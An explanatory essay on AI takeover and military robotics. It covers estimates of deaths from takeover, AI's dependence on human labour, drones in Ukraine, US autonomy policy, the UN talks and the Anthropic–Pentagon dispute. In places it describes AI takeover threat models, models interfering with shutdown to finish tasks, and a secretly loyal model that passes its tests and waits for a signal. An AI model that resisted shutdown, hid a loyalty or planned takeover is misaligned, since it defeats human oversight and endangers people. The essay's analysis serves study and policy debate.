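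People who study AI takeover disagree about how many people would survive it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is roughly half of everyone alive. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and might help them keep human allies for a while. But both the takeover and the expansion afterwards could kill a great many people.

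In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He doubts there would be much middle ground, because people who saw industry making the planet unlivable would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. This argument is more convincing for the years after robots can do all the work, because before then a war against its own workforce would deprive the AI of labour it needed. Both estimates are personal guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort.

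### How many people are still indispensable?

Cotra roughly guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people, but in their interview Cotra and Lee discussed how that number might shrink. Cotra thinks it matters a lot whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

Suppose one person in 100,000 would knowingly work for an AI that had turned against everyone else. Out of eight billion people, that is 80,000 volunteers, which could be plenty if the AI needed 5,000 workers and could train them, but only 0.2% of the workforce if it needed 40 million. Forcing people to work also gets easier when the AI needs fewer of them, since guarding a few sites takes far fewer armed robots than guarding every mine and power line in the world.

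Cotra asked Lee whether millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people to do the remaining work, like the person in a nearly automated factory who still picks things up and puts them down. Lee didn't think so, because too many small jobs need a person on site and those jobs are too far apart for one community of workers to do them all. He first suggested that tens of millions of people would be needed, then said he didn't know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

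Lee had in mind a modern civilisation with all its products. An AI that only needed to keep itself running could do without most of them, so it might need fewer people than he expects. But its workers would need food, housing and medical care, and so would the people who provided those. If each worker in the AI's supply chain needed two others for support, 10 million workers would require 30 million people in total.

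Even if the high guesses are right, most people would be unprotected, because eighty million is only 1% of the world's population. An AI that killed many of the others would risk wrecking supply chains it didn't fully understand. That risk is a reason for caution, but a much weaker one than the certainty of losing everybody.

Cotra has since proposed a way to describe the decline in AI's need for people. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones, which apply to AI production, meaning the whole business of making and powering AI systems:

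- Adequacy: if all the people left, machines could just about keep producing.
- Parity: output would fall further if the AIs left than if the people did.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner now only slows a computer down.

At around adequacy, an AI could survive without people, so killing everyone would no longer be suicide. People would still be useful until supremacy, so an AI that wanted high output would have a reason to keep them until then. People may not know when AI has reached adequacy. Cotra makes this point about AI research, because no company would hand that work over entirely to machines that could barely do it. The same reasoning applies at least as well to power stations.

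### An AI that misjudges, or doesn't care

So far we have assumed that the AI plans carefully and wants to survive, but AI Impacts admits that it might not. An AI without long-term aims might not mind dooming itself, although it would also have less reason to seek power. People sometimes commit murder-suicide, and an AI might do the equivalent.

Levin thinks present-day behaviour makes this more plausible. In Levin's view, when AI systems defy people they have usually lapsed into a "hallucinatory, psychotic, or self-consciously malicious persona", so a future system might do something terrible "even at high cost and risk to itself." This may not describe every case, since Potapov cites experiments in which some leading models occasionally interfered with a shutdown mechanism when they had a task to finish, which looks more like single-mindedness than madness. But a model fixated on its task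 is also unlikely to plan for the upkeep of its hardware.

An AI that values its survival could also doom itself by mistake. One commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the example, a fairly limited AI plays at being a villain and seizes enough computers, communications and power to wreck society. When it later needs maintenance, it calls the right people, but nobody is left to answer. The commenter thought a disaster like this might come sooner than a competent takeover because it requires less ability.

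By contrast, another commenter argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would probably have become self-sufficient already. If both commenters are right, dependence protects people best from an AI that is clever enough to understand it needs them but not clever enough to do without them. Nobody knows how long AI would stay at that stage.

### Noah Smith's change of mind

On 13 February, Smith (2026) wrote in his economics newsletter that humanity's destiny was mostly outside its control (*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*). Three years earlier he had argued that large language models wouldn't destroy the human race, so readers asked what had changed. He answered in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the gloomy tone was partly due to his pet rabbit's illness, but that he had also become more worried about catastrophe.

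In 2023 Smith reasoned that a language model could only talk, so it could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. He now thinks he overlooked that computer code is a language too. Models that write and run software can act on the world without persuading anyone.

He still thinks extermination by robots is some way off, because an AI would first have to control its whole supply chain, and he considers today's robots rudimentary. He also thinks AI would need better long-term memory to survive alone. He expects that by the time an AI could do all this, it would see peaceful coexistence as the better choice, because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This is the weakest part of his case, because in the same post he compares a robot takeover to the European conquest of Native Americans, and the Europeans were the richer side.

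Smith's new fear is that a software failure could disrupt the food supply. Nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it before long. If that software stopped working, through a fault or sabotage by an AI, he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks, and they might have forgotten how to fix it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which software developers who used AI help to learn a new tool scored 17% lower on a quiz about it. One quiz taken soon after the task is weak evidence about what programmers will be able to do in ten years.

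He doesn't put this at the top of his list, because several companies make capable AI and people could probably use one system to repair the damage done by another. That plan would fail if the AIs worked together or locked people out. An AI that needed human workers would have good reason not to starve them on purpose, but it could still do so by accident.

Smith worries most that a person could use AI to engineer a disease that kills enormous numbers of people. That would take neither an army of robots nor an AI that wanted power.

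One of Smith's readers suggested watching the people who run the AIs, especially in authoritarian countries. Once machines can do all the work, the reader wrote, people stop being a source of profit and become a cost. Rulers have always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over them. TheZvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, makes the same point about a society that hands over more and more decisions to AI. For now, the system has to keep people around to do the work, but "Later, it won't." Ordinary people could lose their power over rulers even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

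### What human labour protects against

| Harm | How much the need for human labour helps |
|---|---|
| A competent AI deliberately kills everyone | A lot while it needs tens of millions of people, less if it expects a shutdown soon or can live on salvage |
| A competent AI kills a large share of people | Somewhat, because it would risk breaking its own supply chains |
| An AI takes control and keeps people working | Very little, though it has a reason to keep its workers alive |
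| A reckless or mistaken AI wrecks the systems people live on | Not at all |
| A person uses AI for mass killing | Not at all |
| A ruler uses AI to hold power against the public's wishes | Somewhat, for as long as the ruler needs workers who could refuse |

If an AI took control while it still needed people, they could in principle stop it by refusing to work. They would first have to realise that it had taken control, which most people in AI 2027 never do. They would also have to choose carefully which work to stop. A strike by grid operators would cut power to homes and hospitals as well as data centres, and many data centres have backup generators, so people might suffer before the AI did. Data-centre crews could do more damage to the AI and less to everyone else, and there are few enough of them to organise. But a group that small would also be easier for the AI to pay off, threaten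 or replace with robots.

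## How close are armies to fielding robots that fight without people?

Armies already have weapons that can choose a target and attack it without further human action, but no army has publicly shown a robot force that could fight for long without people. In Ukraine, where both sides use huge numbers of drones, people still pick most of the targets and do most of the steering. Software is taking over some of that work, but it has done much less to replace the soldiers who load, launch, recover and repair the drones.

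### From finding a target to attacking it

Militaries call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain". The table shows roughly who or what did each step in 2025 and 2026.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Drones, satellites and radar search an area | Machines collect the images and signals, and people and software go through them |
| Identify | Someone works out what an object is and whose it is | Software often makes a suggestion, and a person usually confirms it |
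| Decide | Someone weighs the value of the target against the risk to civilians | People, except in some defensive systems, anti-radar weapons and a small number of newer drones |
| Approach | The weapon travels to the target | A remote pilot for most short-range drones, a preset route for most long-range ones |
| Strike | The weapon steers through the last seconds | A pilot, or software that has locked onto the target |
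| Check | Someone looks at the damage | Mostly people watching video from another drone |

An autonomous weapon both chooses and strikes its target. A drone that flies itself 1,000 kilometres to a refinery doesn't qualify if a person entered the refinery's location, and neither does one that steers itself into a tank its pilot has marked. People often confuse such drones with autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

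Weapons that do qualify have existed for decades. Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a person would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radars that are transmitting. Very few civilian objects look like a missile flying towards a ship or transmit like an air-defence radar. Telling an enemy soldier from a farmer or a friendly soldier is much harder.

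Much of the recent growth in military AI has been in software that suggests targets to people. American forces used Anthropic's model Claude to help find nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing the Washington Post. Checking each target for ten minutes would have taken about 21 officers, each working one eight-hour shift. So human review need not take many people, but a ten-minute check could easily miss an error in the underlying data.

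Early in that war, an American strike hit a girls' school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The military had labelled the school a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It isn't publicly clear whether AI played any part in selecting the school as a target.

The US military expects AI to make more targeting decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions under current practice. It describes future systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors, and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded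 that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, which is compatible with the doctrine because its chapter on AI is about the future.

### Drones in Ukraine

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but people fly nearly all of these drones. The typical attack drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) model, which a pilot crashes into the target while watching video from its camera. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

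Early in 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming is one of the main reasons, because it can cut the radio link just before the drone arrives.

This gives both armies a strong reason to automate the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target, and software on the drone follows it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Much of the information about these systems comes from their makers and users, and results presumably vary a lot with the weather and the target. Also in 2025, the Pentagon paid the drone software company Auterion to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. That is enough for less than 1% of the FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy, although other companies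 supply similar kits.

Both sides also beat jamming without autonomy by flying some drones on a thin optical fibre, many kilometres long, that carries the video and the pilot's commands. As long as the fibre holds, a person can stay in control to the end of the flight. So jamming doesn't make autonomous weapons inevitable, though the fibre limits a drone's range and each drone still needs a pilot.

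A few drones seem to go further and choose targets themselves. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets using an onboard AI computer. Ukrainian companies have made similar claims about their own products, though they have reason to exaggerate. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone's computer was capable of, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular drone chose its own target or a person chose it before launch.

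The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reported that both armies were relying more and more on autonomous targeting by September 2026, but it gave no numbers. In November, activists still considered it uncommon for drones to strike on their own.

### Ground robots and swarms

Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, and a smaller number lay mines or carry machine guns. President Zelensky said in April 2026 that they had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. Remote operators drive nearly all of these robots.

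Ukrainian units have also attacked with robots alone. In December 2024, a National Guard brigade reported using dozens of ground robots and drones to assault Russian positions near Kharkiv without sending infantry. In July 2025, another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. These accounts come from the units themselves, which were also recruiting and raising money. Even if they are accurate, the army still needed soldiers to steer the machines from a safer place.

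A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that one person can direct the group. Companies have put on light shows with more than 10,000 drones, but these are not swarms because each drone follows a route planned in advance.

The best-documented combat swarms are small. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical mission involved three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, which coordinated with each other to time their strikes. People still chose the target area and authorised the attack. The company had tested the software with up to 25 drones.

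China has shown swarms outside combat that are much larger than the three drones used in battle. In January 2026 its state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones with a system from a military university. The report didn't show how the swarm would cope with jamming or enemy fire, which are the conditions that matter in Ukraine.

### Armed quadrupeds and humanoids

China and the United States have both put guns on four-legged robots. Chinese troops brought one with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, and the army displayed heavier "robot wolves" at its parade in Beijing in September 2025. American soldiers have tested one that is meant to shoot down drones with a rifle that AI helps to aim. One of the tests was in Saudi Arabia in 2024. Marines had earlier fired a practice rocket from a robot dog.

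All of these were trials or displays. Neither country has published how often the robots hit their targets, how they cope with mud and rubble, or how long they run before breaking down. Four-legged robots climb stairs and cross rough ground better than wheeled ones, but a drone can usually reach the same target faster and for less money. This may be why four-legged robots have played such a small part in Ukraine.

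Humanoids are further behind, and there is no well-documented case of one killing anyone in battle. The American start-up Foundation sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine in early 2026 for trials that focused on reconnaissance and moving supplies. Its chief executive has talked about making 50,000 humanoids by the end of 2027, about three times as many as the whole world made in 2025, so the target is best read as a pitch to investors. In July 2025 a commentary in the Chinese army's newspaper warned that faulty humanoids could kill indiscriminately and called for research on the ethics and law of using them.

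Robots still struggle to load a dishwasher, but shooting needs much less dexterity, and a wheeled machine can already carry a gun. A humanoid would be more useful to an army for the jobs around the fighting, such as changing batteries and carrying ammunition, which currently keep people close to the front.

### How many people do the robots need?

An FPV drone crew in Ukraine typically has about four people: a pilot, a navigator, someone who prepares the drones and their explosives, and a driver. If software did all the flying and navigating, the crew would still need the other two. Swarmer's software made a bigger difference, because each mission took three people instead of the nine needed to control the drones separately. Even so, the missions used three people for every two bombers.

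Larger drones need many more people. In 2011 the US Air Force used about 168 people to keep one Predator drone over an area around the clock. AI could now do much of the work of the pilots and of the analysts who watched the video. But roughly 60 of the 168 launched, recovered and maintained the aircraft, and robots can't yet do most of that work.

Ground robots also need frequent reloading and servicing. In late 2025 a Ukrainian unit said a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it, but it reportedly had to be reloaded and serviced about every 48 hours. Without this, it would have run out of ammunition or power within days.

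One-way attack drones avoid some of this work because nobody has to recover, recharge or repair them after a strike, but they shift the labour to factories. If assembling and testing an FPV drone takes three hours, which is only a guess, making 4.5 million a year would take about 7,500 full-time workers, not counting the people who make the motors, batteries and chips. Each drone flies once for half an hour and does nothing towards building its replacement, so a force of them can't meet the earlier condition for a fleet that sustains itself unless other robots or people make more.

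An army can still prepare an attack so that nobody has to be nearby when it starts. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones at Russian air bases from trucks parked nearby, whose roofs opened by remote control. According to Zelensky, each drone had its own pilot, and the preparations took a year and a half. Autonomous drones would not have needed pilots on the day, but people would still have had to build, load and position everything. The need for human support therefore limits a long campaign much more than it limits a single prepared strike.

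The American military expects specialists to keep doing this work. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that one of its first tasks was to give the armed services directions on career fields for robotics. The memo's deadline for nominating a commander is 7 January 2027, and the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October that year.

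That schedule may slip. Congress must act to create such a command, and support there looks "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Hegseth can, however, delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. An earlier programme, Replicator, was meant to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered hundreds.

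### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require a human to approve every attack. Many people believe that US policy does, and officials sometimes encourage the idea. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate. A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

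For most autonomous weapons, the main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three of them must approve a weapon before formal development and three before the military fields it, and two officials take part both times. They check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions;
- realistic tests have covered what an enemy might do to interfere with it;
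- trained operators can understand it, activate it and deactivate it;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have reviewed it under the law of war.

Some weapons skip this review. The table applies the directive's categories to a few examples.

| Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone steers itself into a tank that its operator has selected | No, because a person chose the target |
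| A gun on a crewed ship shoots down missiles while an operator can stop it | No, because it is a supervised defence against objects |
| A supervised gun does the same for an uncrewed boat | No, for the same reason |
| A jammer picks out and disrupts enemy equipment without physical force | No, because it is non-lethal and aimed at objects |
| A drone searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes |
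| A robot selects and shoots people | Yes |

The last two rows describe weapons that the directive allows if they pass review. The directive does not ban machines that choose to kill people or limit how many autonomous weapons the military may own. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A provision archived in AGORA as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make notice of such waivers a requirement of federal law.

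The directive also requires a new review if a change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it well outside what the reviewers approved. This matters for drones that could receive a different model overnight. But someone has to judge whether the change is large enough, which is hard when nobody can fully predict the model's behaviour from its code.

This is department policy, so the department can rewrite it. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It also calls for systems that respect the chain of command and for faster adoption. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, and as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

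Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the rewrite because the military wants reliable weapons. He has a point, since a drone that attacks its own side is useless to a commander. But soldiers also want weapons quickly. Hegseth said in January that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment."

Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts.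 The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are separate from the directive, but any review process depends on the staff who carry it out.

Congress could make the rules harder to change. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved a set of them. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. It would also write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents. But it uses the directive's central phrase without defining it, so it would have the same gap.

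### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war still applies to them, so an army may not deliberately attack civilians with them. Governments disagree about whether that law is enough.

Governments have argued about rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. About 100 countries want binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose that, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

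China has said it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that a person cannot stop once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban like that and keep developing nearly everything it has shown in public.

The text under discussion became weaker in 2026. Fakti reports that on 4 September, the last day of a session, American and Russian diplomats had several passages removed over about 15 hours. One would have required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Another would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. According to RTVI, the two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments.

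American policy is in some ways stricter than the rules American diplomats would accept from others. Directive 3000.09 requires tests of whether a weapon will function as expected, which is close to requiring predictability. But a government can waive or rewrite its own directive, while a treaty would bind it. Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

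The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement but didn't get the consensus they needed. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The result was a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to draw up an "instrument", which could be anything from a treaty to a list of recommendations, and to advise on whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. The committee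 wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest.

The talks have moved on from discussing definitions to drafting rules, as Nakamitsu says. But any country that blocked a binding mandate in November can also block a binding result in 2028, so this process looks unlikely to produce a strong treaty unless at least one of the big military powers changes its mind.

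Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, and the Assembly decides by majority vote. Some observers and former military officials say countries should be ready to take this route, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Campaigners took it with landmines in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention disappointed them, and most of the world joined the resulting ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries that had joined began leaving in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might well discourage their use in smaller wars, but it would do little to restrain the armies most able to build a large robot force.

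### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued over rules for governments, the American company Anthropic tried to limit the Defense Department's use of its AI model, Claude, through a contract. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy Anthropic had written for government customers. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

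The talks failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic's main argument on weapons is that today's AI models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that operational decisions belong to the military and says the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

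The Pentagon argues that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers said the restrictions left the department unsure how it could use Claude and might disable systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, according to the appeal record described in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media. In a June memorandum, Trump turned the same concern into general policy, telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on.

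Anthropic and the Pentagon each have a stronger case on one part of the dispute. The Pentagon says its AI doesn't select or strike targets alone, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic's limit on weapons was interfering with current operations. But an army has good reason not to build its plans around a product whose maker can veto some uses. The Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another company. The designation went further because it also affected other companies' choices about which AI to use.

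The practical effect on autonomous weapons is probably small for now. The drones in Ukraine that follow or choose targets run compact image-recognition programs and don't need a large language model like Claude. Such a model would matter more for directing many weapons at once or choosing targets across a whole campaign.

Courts have reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the Pentagon's action against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" under a statute that defines supply-chain risk mainly as sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The second statute covers anyone who could "manipulate" a system, and the majority read that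 word to include controlling how a product operates, whatever the motive. Anthropic argues that under this reading, almost any government contractor could count as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the September ruling stands, and a company can still lose its place in the military's supply chain for refusing to let its model run autonomous weapons.

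## When would a robot army be dangerous whatever model ran it?

A robot army would be dangerous with any model in charge if one order, hack or software fault could turn most of it against people who had no means of stopping it. No army has publicly shown a force like that. It would meet five conditions:

- It can kill or coerce people without a person agreeing each time.
- It is large compared with the forces that could stop it.
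- A shared control channel reaches most of it. This means a command link, software update or common model through which one order or fault can spread to many robots.
- It can operate for a long time without human crews.
- No separate force can disable it.

All five conditions describe the robots and how people have organised them, and none depends on the model's aims. A force that fails to meet one of them can still kill a lot of people. For example, thousands of one-way drones could do so in a prepared strike without needing to last long. But each unmet condition gives people a chance to limit or end the harm.

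### How the conditions work

Some dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on protesters. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, made this point in a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He suggested that with enough autonomous weapons, some of the communist governments that collapsed in 1989 might have held on longer.

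A soldier's refusal doesn't always stop an attack. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. Other officers took the army in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Requiring a person to approve a robot army's targets doesn't necessarily preserve the chance of refusal either. If one officer approves a thousand targets in a shift, only one person might refuse, when there could have been a thousand.

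How large a force has to be depends on who turns up to fight it. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a formula for battles in which both sides aim their fire and shoot equally well. If the sides start with *A* and *B* fighters and *A* is larger, the winner has √(*A*² − *B*²) left. Suppose 10,000 robots seize a capital and the loyal army has 20,000 soldiers. If the soldiers arrive together, they win and lose fewer than 2,700. If they arrive in four groups of 5,000, the robots destroy the first three groups and have 5,000 left to meet the fourth. The two sides then wipe each other out, unless the fourth group hesitates and the robots win.

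Real battles are more complicated than the formula, but it helps explain why coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. A robot force could therefore be dangerous to its own country long before it could beat another country's army.

A shared control channel changes how many robots fail at once more than how many fail in an average year. If 10,000 robots each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of attacking the wrong people, and they fail independently, about ten do so each year, and soldiers can probably deal with ten. If the one in 1,000 chance instead applies to a software update that reaches every robot, the average is still ten a year, but all 10,000 attack at once in one year out of 1,000 and none attack in the other years.

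Cutting a robot army's radio link doesn't necessarily make it less dangerous. Robots that run copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake even when they can't communicate, and a jammed robot can't receive an order to stop.

How long a robot army must run without human crews depends on its purpose, because a coup may be over in days while holding down a country takes years. Crews can also limit misuse by refusing to charge the batteries. If an army of 100,000 robots needs one technician for every ten robots, anyone misusing it would have to persuade or frighten most of its 10,000 technicians. With one for every 1,000, it would need only 100, and a few of the robots could guard them.

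A force that could disable the robots is separate only if it doesn't rely on the same commanders, network or model. An off switch controlled by the defence ministry wouldn't protect against a defence minister who misused the robots. A second robot army meant to contain the first might share its faults if both ran the same model.

### Orders from the owner or a small group

The robots could all work perfectly and their owner could give a terrible order. In a 2025 report from Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, and that AI could remove this need by doing the others' jobs. They describe three ways this could happen:

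- A leader makes military AI loyal to one person. This could happen in the open, because a demand that robots obey the head of state can sound like ordinary military discipline.
- Someone at an AI developer trains a model to serve a hidden master. The model passes its tests, the military installs it, and it waits for a signal. If the developer uses that model to help build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
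- A few people get exclusive use of the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

A secretly loyal model is a borderline case, since its official users never wanted it to serve anyone else. It still belongs with the cases where people give bad orders, because a person chose the loyalty and decides how to use it.

Robots could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who must go along with it. As an invented example, suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 12%. If robots cut the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to about 73%. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may set off others, and a plot that looks certain to win may attract people who would have refused on their own.

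In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, with a powerful AI controlling them locally and an even more powerful one coordinating them worldwide. He thinks they could be an "unbeatable army" that could defeat any other military and follow every citizen around. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use the army without anyone else's cooperation.

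Amodei worries most about China's government, then about democracies with advanced AI. Democracies have laws against turning the army on the public, such as the American Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops for policing. Amodei thinks leaders might get round such safeguards because AI tools take so few people to operate. He also worries about AI companies, though he admits this is awkward to say as the head of one.

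In March, Amodei gave the example of one leader controlling 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). No army has shown anything close to this. DroneXL (2026) cites a Chinese demonstration with 200 drones per operator. At that ratio, 10 million drones would need 50,000 operators, which is still enough people for a refusal to matter. The danger Amodei describes depends on software that can do the operators' work as well as fly the drones.

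Scharre agrees about the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size. He told 80,000 Hours that dictators already rule with the support of a minority, and that AI might let them rule with a smaller one. But he wanted to hear exactly how one person or a small group would carry out a coup. He thought such a coup would probably require armed forces much more automated than today's, and he was more worried about people using AI to take over large companies or manipulate what the public reads.

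Obedient robots would also prevent some harm, because human soldiers commit atrocities that nobody ordered and kill civilians out of fear or exhaustion. Scharre thinks there is a very strong case that AI could spare civilians by hitting military targets more precisely. He adds that this works only if the army is trying to spare them, so it would not protect civilians whom the robots are ordered to kill.

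### Seizure by an outsider

Someone could also take over robots that other people had built and paid for. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers what might happen if attackers used very capable AI to hijack civilian machines, including driverless vehicles, delivery drones and household humanoids, and turn them into weapons. It doesn't cover robots that an enemy country builds for war.

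Their main example is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach:

1. Hijacked robots, drones and ground vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area.
2. Driverless cars block the highways so that emergency services can't get through.
3. Driverless locomotives block the railway lines into the ports.

About a million people live or work close enough to be at direct risk from the blasts, fires and chemicals. The ports account for a third of America's container shipping capacity. Vermeer and colleagues add that the country might then lack trained people to repair the damage, because robots had taken over many repair jobs. So a society that had automated its maintenance could be slower to recover from losing control of its robots.

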